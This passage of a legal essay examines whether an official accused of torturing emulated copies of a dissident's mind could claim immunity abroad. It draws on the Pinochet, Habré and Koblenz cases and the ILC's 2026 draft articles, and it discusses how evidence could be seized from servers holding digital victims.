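Lord Goff also worried that governments would use the exception against their enemies. He imagined a country sympathetic to the IRA, the armed group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, asking a third country to extradite a British minister or police inspector accused of acquiescing in a single act of torture. His example makes the ruling look less attractive to states that expect to benefit from it. Diplomats were still making the same objection in 2026.

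His reading of the text is probably better than the majority's, because treaties rarely remove important rights without saying so. But the majority better explained why the treaty exists. A court that accepted his view would have to explain why states promised to arrest foreign officials they could not try.

### Six judges and several reasons

The six judges in the majority reached the same result for different reasons. Prosecutors in State C therefore could not assume that every version of the argument covered the officer.

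| Judge | Why Pinochet had no immunity for torture | What the officer's prosecutors would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Browne-Wilkinson | The Convention's system would be pointless if torture counted as an official function | The acts were torture under the Convention |
| Lord Hutton | International law does not accept torture as a function of a head of state | The same; a single act is enough |
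| Lord Saville | By joining the Convention, Chile had agreed that foreign courts could try its officials for torture | State A has joined too |
| Lord Hope | Chile could no longer object on behalf of an official accused of systematic or widespread torture | The torture was systematic or widespread |
| Lord Millett | An immunity can't match the crime exactly, and customary law had already excluded it for large-scale state torture | Convention torture, or state torture on a large scale |
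| Lord Phillips | No settled rule had ever given officials this immunity in trials for international crimes | Torturing a copy is an international crime |

Lord Hope's version is the hardest to satisfy. A thousand interrogations look systematic, but the defence could repeat its argument that the officer had tortured one man a thousand times. Lord Phillips's version puts more of the burden on the defence, which would have to prove that a rule of immunity existed before the court considered whether the Convention had removed it.

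### How Chad gave up Habré's immunity

Prosecutors do not need these arguments if the suspect's own state waives his immunity. In October 2002 Chad's justice minister wrote to the Belgian judge investigating Habré that the former president could not claim any immunity from the Chadian authorities, because a national conference had lifted it in 1993. The International Court of Justice later quoted the letter in its judgment against Senegal.

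Chad's government had little reason to protect Habré, since its president, Idriss Déby, had overthrown him in 1990. Waivers are most likely when a new government regards the suspect as an enemy. They are much less likely for someone like the officer, whose employers are still in power and may have ordered what he did.

Even after the waiver, an appeal court in Dakar declined in November 2005 to rule on Belgium's extradition request because it considered Habré immune for acts he had performed as president. The International Court of Justice made no finding of immunity in *Belgium v. Senegal*, although the International Law Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3729th meeting* (2026) reports that the Indian member, Bimal Patel, called it the best example of a case upholding functional immunity. Patel may have been thinking of the Dakar decision, which seems to fit his description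 better.

A waiver can also be partial. *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction* (Fife, 2026) recounts that the Commission's drafting committee discussed whether a state might let an official give evidence abroad without letting anyone prosecute him. State A could use such a waiver to look cooperative, allowing the officer to tell State C where the servers are while insisting that nobody try him for what he did on them. If the copies are still running, State C might reasonably accept, since finding them quickly could matter more than convicting him.

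### German and French rulings

The Lords had relied on a treaty about torture. German judges later reached a similar result for war crimes by relying on customary law, so they did not need to show that the defendant's state had agreed to anything.

The defendant was a former lieutenant in the Afghan army. He and others had abused three captured Taliban fighters during an interrogation, and he had displayed the body of a dead Taliban commander like a trophy. On 28 January 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that functional immunity did not prevent a German court from trying him. The first Koblenz verdict came less than a month later. Both Koblenz defendants had also worked for a foreign government, so a ruling for the Afghan officer would have put that trial in serious doubt.

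The court's summary of its decision referred to lower-ranking officials, which raised the question of whether a general or a minister might still be immune. The reasons for trying a lieutenant, though, seem to apply more strongly to those who give him orders. In 2024 Germany's parliament wrote the exception into law, so functional immunity no longer bars a trial for any offence in the country's code of international crimes.

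The German statute would not necessarily help against the officer. The code covers torture as a war crime or a crime against humanity, but Germany has no separate crime matching the Convention's definition. German prosecutors who charged an isolated act of torture as bodily harm would have to find another answer to a plea of immunity. A state that copied the German law for digital minds would need to add the new offence to its list of exceptions to immunity.

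France changed its position more sharply. In January 2021 its highest criminal judges held that American officials were immune from a case that two Frenchmen, Nizar Sassi and Mourad Benchellali, had brought over their treatment at Guantánamo Bay. The two men complained to the European Court of Human Rights and lost in 2024. According to the Lieber Institute's *ILC Draft Articles on Immunity of State Officials* (2026), the court reaffirmed that serious allegations do not remove functional immunity, even when the conduct breaks a peremptory norm.

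On 25 July 2025 France's Court of Cassation, its highest court for civil and criminal cases, ruled on both immunities. It held that functional immunity did not protect Adib Mayaleh, a former governor of Syria's central bank, from charges of complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity. In a separate case, it annulled a 2023 arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad over chemical attacks because he was still president when French judges issued it. Assad had since lost power, so the judges could issue a new warrant, and they did so within days.

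The two results are consistent. Assad's alleged crimes were at least as serious as Mayaleh's, but the first warrant against him failed because he was president at the time. Having to wait until a president leaves office matters more when the victims are digital. Some human witnesses will usually still be alive by then, but a ruler who controls the servers can delete every copy of a digital victim while he is still immune.

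### The International Law Commission's draft articles

The International Law Commission began work on officials' immunity in 2007 and adopted 17 draft articles on second reading on 15 May 2026. The articles aren't binding, but courts often treat the Commission's work as evidence of what the law is.

Draft article 6 lists nine crimes for which functional immunity does not apply:

- genocide
- crimes against humanity
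- war crimes
- apartheid
- torture
- enforced disappearance
- aggression
- slavery
- the slave trade

The Commission had earlier left slavery off the list, partly because crimes against humanity already covered it, but added it on second reading, along with aggression and the slave trade. Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026), a critical article by the Chinese lawyer Hua Deng, notes that Sierra Leone was the only state to suggest including slavery in its written comments.

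The addition might help protect digital minds. The 1926 Slavery Convention defines a slave as a person over whom someone exercises the powers of an owner. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove control but not severe pain, the hardest thing to establish about a copy. If an official ran emulated minds as unpaid clerks and sold or deleted them at will, control would be easy to show. The word "person" would still be an obstacle, as it is for torture.

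The Commission normally adopts its texts by consensus, but it could not agree on this article, then numbered 7. The Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) dates the recorded vote to 28 April, and *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission* (Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, 2026) reports 23 votes in favour, 4 against and 3 abstentions. In 2017, an earlier version covering six crimes had passed by 21 votes to 8, with one abstention. Opposition had fallen since then, but only 12 of the 34 members from 2017 were still on the Commission.

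The main dispute was whether the exception is existing law or a proposal. If it is already part of customary law, a court can generally apply it even when the suspect's state has joined no relevant treaty. If it is a proposal, states must first accept it. The Russian member, Evgeny Zagaynov, who had asked for the vote, said that only three members had described the exception as existing custom in 2025, while at least ten had denied that it was. By his count, 54 national delegations discussed the article in the UN General Assembly's legal committee that year, of which 8 said the exception was existing law and 15 said it was not. He was an opponent and chose how to classify the speeches, and Fedorov and colleagues were his research assistants. But even on his figures, 31 delegations took no position.

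At least one of the 23 members who voted for the article did not think the exception was already law. In *Explanation of vote by Mario Oyarzábal on Draft Article 7*, Oyarzábal (2026) supported the article as a desirable development but was not persuaded that state practice showed even a clear trend towards it. A judge therefore has reason to be careful about citing the 23 votes as evidence of existing law.

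The opponents also attacked the evidence. Patel argued that many of the precedents rested on consent, such as Germany's unconditional surrender in 1945, which led to the Nuremberg trials, and the treaties that authorised other courts. The Lieber Institute article adds a criticism by the French member, Mathias Forteau, that the report supporting the exception did not show that the defendants' home states had claimed immunity in the criminal cases it cited. A government may stay silent because it has decided not to protect a disgraced official or has not noticed the trial, so its silence proves little about what it thinks the law is.

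Patel wanted the Commission to count the cases that prosecutors never bring. He gave the example of a French prosecutor who declined to pursue Donald Rumsfeld and explained in a letter that Rumsfeld was immune for acts he had performed in office. The letter is good evidence because the prosecutor gave immunity as his reason. Most decisions not to prosecute are harder to use as evidence. A prosecutor may lack money or witnesses, or the foreign ministry may have asked for the case to be dropped, and none of these reasons shows a belief that international law forbids a trial.

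Before the vote, according to the Lieber Institute, Austria, Spain, Ukraine and several others regarded the exceptions as existing or emerging custom, while states including Brazil, Japan, Russia and the United States did not. Chile was in the first group, although it had defended Pinochet's immunity in the House of Lords 27 years earlier. Germany had written an exception into its own law in 2024 but reported significant doubts about whether the Commission's longer list reflected custom.

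Carlos Argüello Gómez, the Nicaraguan member, complained that the cited cases had targeted only officials from developing countries whose governments had disagreements with the state holding the trial. The German and French cases fit his description fairly well, since the officials came from Afghanistan and Syria while France had protected the Americans. The pattern gives weaker states a reason to fear that the exception will apply only to their officials, though it doesn't show that those defendants deserved immunity. A treaty protecting digital minds could meet the same suspicion if the countries with most of the data centres also held the trials.

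The UN General Assembly's Sixth (legal) Committee debated the finished articles from 26 to 28 October 2026, according to its *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). Russia rejected the exception to immunity. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI's *Лишение должностных лиц иммунитета недопустимо* (2026) reports that Maksim Musikhin, the foreign ministry's legal director, called the court decisions cited by the Commission breaches of the law, not evidence of a new rule. He warned that states insisting on exceptions could not expect others to respect their own officials' immunity.

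Musikhin also objected to limiting personal immunity to heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers. He said that Russia and China had signed a joint declaration on respecting officials' immunity, and suggested that the Assembly put off further steps for several years. Fedorov and colleagues had expected the Assembly to take note of the articles and leave open whether to turn them into a treaty. For now, the officer's prosecutors would be safer relying on the Convention than on the Commission's draft.

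### The officer and his president

Suppose that State A has joined the Convention. If State C's judges accept that a copy is a "person" and follow the *Pinochet* ruling, the officer loses his immunity and the trial can go ahead. This would be true even if he was acting under orders or State A had approved the operation, because his superiors would lose their immunity too.

If the judges decide that a copy is not a "person", the officer is in a much stronger position. State C could still charge him under its law of 2045, but State A never agreed to that law, only to the Convention. The Convention lets states adopt wider definitions of torture in their own law, but one state can't remove another's immunity by widening a definition. The Commission's text supports this, since it refers to crimes as international law defines them. State C could therefore make the officer's conduct a crime and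 still be unable to try him for it.

Prosecutors would also have to face this question early. Under the draft articles, a state must decide on immunity before it starts criminal proceedings against a foreign official. Before applying the exception, senior authorities must have substantial grounds to believe that the official committed one of the nine crimes. State C might therefore have to take a position, before any expert testifies at trial, on whether the copies are persons who can suffer.

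The draft does ease one problem from the arrest. State C would normally have to notify State A before starting proceedings, but Fife explains that the drafters added an exception for cases where notice would endanger the investigation. This could give State C time to ask for a freeze on the servers. It would still have to tell State A once it had detained him, as under the Convention.

To claim immunity for the officer, State A would have to say that he was acting for the state when he tortured the copies. In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, the International Court of Justice observed that a state claiming immunity for its officials takes responsibility for any wrongful acts they committed. The Commission's drafters considered writing this into their text but thought it raised too many unsettled questions. State A might prefer to say that the officer acted on his own. That would give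 State C a reason to reject immunity, but the officer's lawyers would use the same claim to argue that he had acted privately and so had not committed torture under the Convention.

State B would have a stronger case against immunity, because the officer used machines on its territory without its consent. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in a New Zealand harbour, killing a photographer. New Zealand sent two of them to prison even though France admitted they had acted under orders. Lawyers disagree about how far this territorial exception goes, but State B could rely on it to try the officer for espionage or misuse of computers. It would not have to decide whether the copies were persons, but its verdict would not recognise them as victims.

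State C could not try State A's serving head of state, even with a recording of him ordering the torture. It could keep the evidence and wait until he left office. Age would limit that wait for a human president, but if State A were ruled by an emulated mind that never aged, and its constitution let him stay in office, his personal immunity might have no natural end. In the Yerodia judgment, the court noted that international courts can sometimes try people whom foreign national courts cannot, but international courts still need somebody to make the arrest. Patel's list of recent practice includes Mongolia's refusal to arrest Vladimir Putin for the International Criminal Court on the ground that he was a serving head of state.

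State A could also protect the officer by appointing him to an office that carries personal immunity, such as foreign minister. The immunity would cover what he had done before his appointment. Or State A could simply send him abroad as part of an official delegation. In 2015 British police did not arrest an Egyptian general accused of responsibility for torture, because he was visiting on a special mission. The Court of Appeal held in 2018 that such visitors are immune if the government has agreed to receive them as members of a special mission. State C could refuse to receive the officer on those terms, and he would have no such protection on his week's holiday.

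### The private operator and the state's contractors

A private operator who torments copies for money does not perform official acts, so he cannot claim either immunity. But for the same reason, his conduct usually falls outside the Convention's definition of torture. In that case, State C could try him only for another offence, such as one under its 2045 law.

A treaty that covered both men could accidentally protect the officer. The *Pinochet* argument works because torture under the Convention is always connected with the state, so an immunity for official acts would leave almost nobody to try. If a new treaty made it a crime for anyone to torture a digital mind, officials could argue that their immunity still left private abusers to prosecute, just as immunity for official murders leaves most murderers liable. The drafters could avoid this by stating that functional immunity does not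 apply, which would also answer Lord Goff's objection that states do not give up immunity by silence.

Contractors are an intermediate case between the officer and the operator. Suppose State A's security service hires a company to store the dissident's scan, run the copies and interrogate them. The employee who interrogates them could commit torture under the Convention even though he doesn't work for the government, because he might be acting in an official capacity or at an official's instigation.

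He might then claim immunity as a state official. The Commission defines an official as someone who represents the state or exercises state functions. Fife reports that the drafters considered requiring both, which would have excluded many contractors, but kept the wider definition. Under it, a hired interrogator could probably claim functional immunity for his ordinary work, and would lose it for torture, as the officer would. If a court decided that he was a private person, he would have no immunity, and he could still be guilty of torture if State A's officials had asked for it or knowingly allowed it.

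Companies have tried to claim their government customers' immunity in civil cases. WhatsApp sued the Israeli firm NSO Group in 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to put spyware on about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that it was immune because its customers were foreign governments. An American appeal court rejected this in 2021 because a private company is not a foreign state. That ruling interpreted an American statute on civil claims, so it wouldn't decide a criminal trial in State C, but it suggests that a company can't expect immunity merely because a government hires it.

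The technician who keeps the servers running has a weaker claim to be exercising state functions than the interrogator. The Convention requires states to punish complicity in torture, so prosecutors could charge him if he knew what the machines were for. He would have a good defence if he saw only encrypted files and an electricity bill.

A contractor is hardest to prosecute when its customer has deliberately avoided asking about its methods. State A might send a list of topics and pay for answers, without discussing how the company obtains them. If its officials did not know about the torture, the interrogator might be acting privately and fall outside the Convention. If they suspected it and chose not to find out, prosecutors could argue that they had acquiesced. The contract would probably not show what the officials knew or suspected, and the messages that might show it would be on computers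 belonging to the company or to State A.

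## Obtaining evidence from inside a closed system

If State C's judges reject the officer's claim to immunity, its prosecutors still have to prove what he did on servers they can't inspect without another government's help. The courts that tried Habré and Anwar R. had similar trouble getting evidence from prisons. Investigators could visit Habré's prisons only long after the torturers had left, and Syria's were still operating during Anwar R.'s trial in Koblenz. In both cases, much of the proof came from records the security services had made for their own use.

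### The archive in N'Djamena

In May 2001, Human Rights Watch staff entered the abandoned headquarters of Habré's political police, the Documentation and Security Directorate (DDS), in Chad's capital and found its files, by chance according to Human Rights Watch (2010). The files included death certificates, daily lists of prisoners, intelligence reports, lists of agents and letters addressed to Habré. Human Rights Watch says Chad's government then let a victims' association consult the files and use them freely.

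The victims had already gone to court in Senegal with hundreds of detailed testimonies and the findings of a 1992 Chadian truth commission. *The 'Archives of Terror'*, a book chapter about the discovery of the files, calls them decisive because they corroborated the witnesses' testimony. Many survivors had given their accounts before anyone found the files, so they couldn't have tailored their stories to match.

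Thousands of loose pages are hard to use in court until somebody organises them, so Human Rights Watch scanned the documents and asked statisticians who specialise in human rights abuses for help. According to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Speaking Truth to Power in Chad*, the two organisations designed a way to code each page's contents and details about the page itself, and put the results into a database. The database cross-referenced every person and office named in the papers, so an analyst could look for the same prisoner in several documents or see which reports had gone to whom.

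The analysts counted 12,321 individual victims in the papers, of whom 1,208 had died in detention. The true totals must be higher, because these counts include only people who appear in the surviving documents. The truth commission had attributed more than 40,000 deaths to Habré's government, an estimate that Human Rights Watch says it cannot confirm. The count of 1,208 is more useful to a prosecutor because each death is documented.

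The defence could still have blamed the deaths on disease in a poor country. To test that explanation, the statisticians compared death rates inside and outside the prisons. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Press Release, Chad, January 2010* (2010) gives between 30 and 87 deaths per 1,000 prisoners, compared with fewer than 25 per 1,000 for Chad as a whole in the 1970s and 1990s. The national figure includes babies and old people, who die far more often than working-age adults, so the real difference was probably larger.

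The archive's main weakness is that nobody can account for it between Habré's fall in 1990 and its discovery. The government that overthrew him controlled the building throughout, and its agents could have removed papers that embarrassed people still in office. Adding false papers would have been harder, because each forged page would have had to match the lists, certificates and letters in thousands of others.

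### How the Caesar photographs reached Germany

The photographs in the Koblenz trial came from a military police photographer code-named Caesar, who led a team of seven in Damascus. Before 2011 the team photographed soldiers who had died in accidents or killed themselves. After the protests began, their superiors sent them to military hospitals to photograph dead civilians, most of whom had come from the intelligence services' detention centres.

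Caesar and Sami, the friend who helped him, did not testify because they feared for their safety. The judges heard their story from Garance Le Caisne, a French journalist who had interviewed Caesar, and from a police officer who had questioned Sami for two days. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's monitoring report on the trial of Anwar R., *Inside the Raslan Trial #16*, records what they said.

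Le Caisne wasn't sure why a government would photograph its own victims. She suggested that the photographers were continuing an old routine, the Syrian state archived nearly everything, and subordinates wanted to show their superiors they had done their job. The judges thought the pictures served as proof that nobody had secretly released the prisoners. Each body usually had one number for the prisoner and another for the intelligence branch that had held him, and a forensic doctor added a third. The doctor also noted a cause of death, often a heart attack, even when the injuries suggested something else.

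Around May 2011, Caesar told Sami that the official reports did not match the bodies. He wanted to defect, but the two men decided he should stay and collect evidence, because they expected the government to fall within a few months. Caesar copied pictures onto a USB stick and carried it home in his belt or sock, and Sami saved them on his computer and wiped the stick. In 2012 they began uploading compressed versions to Google Drive, since the connection was poor and large uploads might have attracted attention. Both men left Syria in the summer of 2013, and someone else smuggled out a hard disk.

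Opposition figures gave a copy to Liechtenstein because they considered it neutral. Germany requested that copy on 13 November 2015 and received two hard drives on 4 February 2016. The drives held 97,693 files, more than half of them duplicates. Sami later gave German prosecutors a version with better image quality.

Writers give different totals for the collection, partly because they count different things. The figure of about 53,000 pictures includes dead soldiers and civilians who had not been detained. Le Caisne gives 28,707 pictures of 6,786 detainees. The judges relied on the German forensic team's count of 26,938 pictures showing at least 6,821 people.

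The files were in poor condition as digital evidence. Sami had renamed and sorted them. Copying and uploading had changed their dates and removed most of the data that a camera stores with each picture. The FBI examined them and found no manipulation of what the pictures showed, except that someone had made the numbers on some cards easier to read.

The German police therefore looked for confirmation outside the files. A witness recognised a dead man in one picture and brought a death certificate obtained with a bribe. The certificate gave the date of death as 30 May 2013, and the picture's file name contained the date 4 June. A former conscript recognised the yard of a military hospital where he had seen the bodies. Another picture was of unclear origin, so the German Aerospace Center compared its trees and vehicles with satellite images and placed it at the same hospital. By about 2018,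 more than 700 families had also recognised relatives in the published photographs. None of these checks could authenticate every file, but together they made large-scale forgery very unlikely.

### What the Cologne expert could and could not see

Markus Rothschild, who runs the forensic medicine department at the University of Cologne, examined the photographs with colleagues for the German police. They kept the files on a stand-alone computer that only two people could use. For each body they recorded its condition, clothing, injuries, signs of medical treatment and probable cause of death. They then compared their findings with what survivors had told the police. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *Inside the Raslan Trial #17* sets out the results.

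| What survivors described | What the photographs showed |
|---|---|
| Guards beat prisoners with cables, tubes and sticks | Pairs of parallel weals, which a long, thin object leaves when someone swings it very hard |
| Prisoners stood for days in packed cells | Badly swollen lower legs, often only one, especially on bodies from Anwar R.'s branch |
| Guards beat the soles of prisoners' feet | Many leg injuries, but the soles were seldom in view |
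| Guards gave electric shocks | Nothing that confirmed it or ruled it out |
| Prisoners had too little food | Starvation, the commonest cause of death that the team could identify with certainty |
| Guards tied up or injured prisoners' genitals | Few injuries there, and no sign that guards had singled out that part of the body |

Almost all the pictures show bodies from the front. Nobody could turn the bodies over or open them, and dirt or plastic sheets hid some injuries. Rothschild could name a cause of death with certainty in only 954 cases, or 14 percent. About half the bodies had no visible injuries from violence, but those prisoners may still have been killed, since suffocation, poisoning and some electric shocks leave no mark visible in a photograph.

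He also refused to draw some conclusions that would have helped the prosecution. When the presiding judge asked about bodies with missing eyes, he said the eyes had probably been lost after death, because there was almost no blood and there were traces of birds and insects near the bodies. When an expert rejects a horrifying claim that the evidence doesn't support, the rest of his testimony is easier to believe.

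The photographs proved very little about deaths in the prison at Branch 251, where Anwar R. worked. The Cologne team counted 110 bodies from that branch, but investigators could date only one of them to the period covered by the charges. That man had bullet wounds and no signs of torture. *Syrian torture trial*, a report from the courtroom, adds that the branch number appears only in the file name, not on his body. Sami had put the branch numbers into the file names, and admitted he might have made small mistakes because he was in a hurry. Witnesses said that most bodies from Branch 251 went to a different hospital, where Caesar did not work.

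The pictures mattered mainly because they showed the same injuries on bodies from many branches, which helped prove that the attack on civilians was systematic. They can serve the same purpose in other trials. Judges in Frankfurt heard a forensic analysis of them in May 2023 at the trial of a Syrian doctor, according to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *Inside the Alaa M. Trial #42*.

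### Survivors, insiders and investigators

The judges depended on people who had been inside Branch 251 to learn what had happened there. They heard around 80 witnesses over 108 trial days, according to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *Inside the Raslan Trial #58*. The Centre's monitors identify most witnesses by number.

One survivor, P4, could count deaths among his cellmates because guards had made him put his fingerprints on documents confirming 13 of them. He also described two more. Another survivor, P36, saw ten dead people in the branch and later watched a prisoner die in hospital. The two men's time in the branch overlapped, so the judges assumed that P36's ten might be among P4's fifteen and added only the death in hospital. With 11 deaths that Eyad A. had described to the police, the total came to 27, compared with the 58 alleged in the indictment.

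Insiders like Eyad A. can explain routines that prisoners never see. Another guard from Branch 251 described how hospital staff recorded heart attacks as the cause of prisoners' deaths and how the death certificates often ended up in the bin. His statement reached Germany through a UN body, the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, which collects evidence on Syria for other countries' prosecutors but has no court of its own. But insiders have reason to play down their own actions, and a prosecutor who needs their help may be slow to charge them.

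The Commission for International Justice and Accountability (CIJA), a private organisation that collects Syrian government documents, supplied papers from a crisis committee of senior security officials. On 18 April 2011 the committee declared that the phase of tolerance was over, and two days later it called for armed violence to defeat the protests. Victims could hardly have provided this evidence themselves, because someone in a cell cannot know what a committee decided. CIJA also provided expert testimony at the trial.

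UN investigators had been working on the same crimes from outside Syria. In a 2016 report, the UN's commission of inquiry accused the government of exterminating detainees as a matter of state policy. Prosecutors can use such reports to decide where to look, but the reports usually conceal witnesses' identities, so defence lawyers can't question those witnesses. A criminal court therefore can't give such a report as much weight as testimony given in person.

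### Connecting the accused to the torture

To convict an official of torture that guards carried out, prosecutors need proof of the torture and linkage evidence, which ties the accused to crimes that other people committed. Linkage evidence is often harder to find, because senior officials rarely enter the cells and don't need to put an order to torture in writing.

Habré's files contained a great deal of evidence. He had created the DDS by decree and made it directly responsible to the presidency, and all four of its directors came from his inner circle. Human Rights Watch reports that he received 1,265 direct communications about the condition of 898 detainees. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group used more than 2,700 administrative records to show how information and orders moved between him and the DDS.

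The Human Rights Data Analysis Group organised its study *State Violence in Chad* around command responsibility, the rule that a superior is guilty of his subordinates' crimes if he controlled them, knew or should have known what they were doing, and failed to stop or punish them. The study examines whether Habré had authority over the senior DDS officials and whether he knew about the deaths. It also reports signs that he did nothing to prevent them.

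A president's handwritten reply is better evidence that he read a letter than the letter itself. The Red Cross had asked for some sick prisoners of war to go to hospital. Someone wrote on the request that from then on no prisoner of war could leave the detention centre except in case of death, and a handwriting expert told the court in Dakar that the writing was Habré's.

In Koblenz the linkage evidence came mostly from witnesses. Anwar R. admitted he had run the investigations section but claimed he had lost his power to his deputy in June 2011. P41, whom security forces arrested that October, contradicted this. The deputy had ordered P41 to write an account of his life, read it, and passed it to Anwar R., who told the guards to show P41 in a way he understood and bring him back when he was "ready cooked". The guards then made P41 stand in his cell for three days and beat him whenever he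 collapsed. P5, a former guard, confirmed that the deputy had never held more than a deputy's role.

The evidence linking Eyad A. to the crimes was much weaker. The judges said they could convict him only because of what he had told the German asylum authority about himself. Germany's highest criminal court had already excluded part of a later police interview because the officers had not properly told him he was a suspect.

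### Weaknesses in the evidence

Most of the Koblenz witnesses described events from eight or more years earlier, and the judges compared their testimony with their earlier police interviews. The judges did not doubt that P46 had been severely mistreated, but his accounts contradicted each other so often that they based no finding on them. They also set aside what another survivor, P32, said about sexual assaults by guards, although she was obviously distressed in court. Trauma can itself make people inconsistent, so this way of weighing evidence will sometimes reject a truthful witness, but a court probably has no better option when a man's freedom depends on the details.

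Some witnesses were too frightened to speak freely. P3 reported threats against his family and then gave testimony with several inconsistencies. According to *Inside the Raslan Trial #24*, by the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre (SJAC), the court let P26 withhold personal details because he feared for his relatives. The presiding judge thought recording the trial would have made the witnesses more insecure. *Scratching the Surface* (2021), by SJAC and the Marburg centre ICWC, responds that a witness might also change his story if he knew the public could never check it. It adds that COVID-19 masks may have helped by partly hiding witnesses' faces.

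Interpretation also caused mistakes. To ensure impartiality, the court used interpreters who weren't Syrian, and they sometimes struggled with dialect or missed the context. Eyad A. had said that "buses" took prisoners to the branch. The judges assumed at least two buses with 15 people in each, and so found 30 victims. But Arabic has a separate form for two of something, so the plural means three or more, and the figure should perhaps have been 45. This mistake favoured the defendant, but an interpreter could just as easily make one that harms a defendant.

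The courts also relied heavily on people who wanted a conviction. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for Habré's trial when it found the archive. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group acknowledges that the statisticians working with Human Rights Watch gave their analysis to the Belgian judge investigating him. Qatar, which supported the Syrian opposition, helped pay for the first expert report on the Caesar photographs. When a judge in Koblenz asked how CIJA had obtained its documents, a police officer replied that CIJA hadn't told the police, who hadn't asked.

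Biased selection is probably a greater danger here than forgery. An activist with an hour in an archive will copy the death certificates and may leave behind a letter in which the accused asks for a prisoner's release. The defence can't easily look for that letter, since it has even less access than the prosecution. When the Koblenz judges sentenced Anwar R., they counted it in his favour that he had helped to free some detainees, but they had learned this from witnesses.

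### What the officer's servers might record

Nobody has collected evidence of crimes against a digital mind, so applying these lessons to the officer means extending ordinary computer forensics to a case it was not designed for.

The officer's servers might hold two useful kinds of record. Logs list what the system did and when, including each command he gave. Saved states are complete files of a copy at one moment, from which someone could restart it. Rothschild had about four photographs of each body, nearly all from the front, but an expert with saved states from before and after an interrogation could look for every change in the copy and use the logs to see what the officer had done in between.

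The officer might well keep such records. DDS officials made their papers to run the prisons, as the Human Rights Data Analysis Group points out. Similarly, the officer needs notes to compare the methods he is trying on a thousand copies, and he needs the original file to restore the copies each evening. But once he has the dissident's secrets, he may want to keep only the answers.

The DDS left its files behind in a building, but the officer could get rid of his in seconds. If he has encrypted them, he only has to destroy the key. Backups at the hosting company might survive, but they would be encrypted too. Some processors can already keep a customer's data encrypted while a program is using it, so the company that owns the machine can't read it. If the officer used one, State B's police could find the right server and still be unable to read the data. In Britain a suspect who refuses to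 hand over a key can go to prison, but in other countries the right not to incriminate oneself may protect him.

He could also falsify the records. Logs are only text, so he could replace the log of a night of torture with one of a polite conversation, and edit a copy's memories to match. His enemies could frame him by writing a false log and giving a digital mind memories of torture that never took place. Judges would have to take both possibilities seriously.

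The best source of evidence may be an insider like Caesar, perhaps a technician who copies files every week and takes them home. If he takes only logs, his position is much like Caesar's when he smuggled out photographs. But saved states are the victims themselves, so anyone who steals the drive from him can torture them again.

### Seizing a server that holds the victims

When police find a running computer, they have to decide whether to cut the power. Cutting it stops anyone from wiping the disks remotely but destroys whatever exists only in the machine's working memory. Investigators often copy that memory first, because it may contain passwords or encryption keys.

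The officer's servers would contain the copies as well as the evidence. If the police cut the power, each copy would lose everything it had experienced since it was last saved. A copy that had never been saved would be lost permanently, and if copies are persons, the police would have killed a victim while trying to secure the evidence. If they left the machines on while planning, the interrogations might continue. The best course would be to pause every copy, save its exact state, and then disconnect the machines. Data centres already do this with ordinary software, but State B's police would need the hosting company's help and some understanding of what the machines were running.

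State C would first have to persuade State B to act. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention could help if both states have joined it. A member can ask another to preserve stored data for at least 60 days while it prepares a full request, and in most cases the other state can't refuse just because its own law doesn't treat the conduct as a crime. State B could therefore have to preserve the copies even if it regards them as data. But an order to preserve stored data does not stop a running program, so the officer's automated interrogations could lawfully continue while the files are preserved.

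Delay would also do more harm than it did in the Syrian case. Liechtenstein was willing to help Germany but still took 83 days to hand over the photographs, and everyone pictured in them was already dead. Copies of a digital mind running at a hundred times normal speed would experience more than 22 years in that time.

### Copying the evidence and proving it genuine

Forensic examiners normally make an exact copy of a disk, lock the original away and work on the copy. They also calculate a hash, a short string of characters derived from all the data, which changes if anyone alters even one bit. The hash lets a court check years later that the data is what the police seized.

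Anyone who holds a copy of a digital mind could start running it, a danger that copies of financial accounts don't pose. Defence lawyers are entitled to examine the evidence against their client, but giving them a disk could put the victims back within the officer's reach. The court could instead keep the files on its own machines and let experts from both sides study them there without running them. A guardian like the one proposed for bringing complaints could decide whether to let a copy run, for example to testify.

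Someone would also have to decide what happens to the files after the case ends. Courts generally return seized property to its owner, so if State B's law treats the copies as property, its courts might send them back to the hosting company or even to the officer's employers. An ordinary police force might erase the disks to free up space.

Prosecutors also have to show a chain of custody, meaning a record of everyone who held an item between its discovery and the trial. In the officer's case the chain would start with the seizure, so it could show that nobody had altered the logs since then, but not that they were accurate when the police arrived. The Caesar files had the same gap, and the German police dealt with it by comparing the files with satellite pictures and a death certificate. State C's prosecutors could compare the logs with the hosting company's invoices, its electricity use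 and telephone companies' records of internet traffic. If a log shows a thousand copies running through the night, the bill for that night should include their computing time.

Experts might also be able to check digital records by replaying them, which no prison archive allows. If the emulation always behaves the same way from the same starting point, they could load an early saved state, feed in the officer's logged actions, and see whether the result matches a later saved state. A match would be extremely hard to fake. But if the copies can suffer, a court that ordered this test would be ordering that one of them be tortured again. The experts could safely replay a few quiet minutes from before the questioning, which would help show that the files belonged together but would leave the interrogation unchecked.

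A copy could be a better witness than a human survivor in one respect, because its memories do not fade while it is switched off. A copy paused in 2045 could describe that day's interrogation in 2050 as if it had just ended. But it might also wake up believing it was still in the cell and the prosecutor was another interrogator. The defence would suggest that someone had edited its memory, and the prosecution would need untouched saved states to answer that. Once the copy starts running, it no longer matches the file the police seized, so the court would have to keep the original file unchanged as evidence, even though, on the prosecution's theory, that file is a person in storage.

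Even perfect logs would not fully connect the officer to the torture. They would show only that someone had used his account, and he could say that a colleague knew his password. The most useful linkage evidence might be on the phone and laptop he brought on holiday, which State C's police could seize when they arrested him. Messages to his superiors could show who gave the orders. If he had boasted of finding a method that hurt more, he would struggle to claim that he thought the screams were mere output.

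### A complete record that does not prove pain

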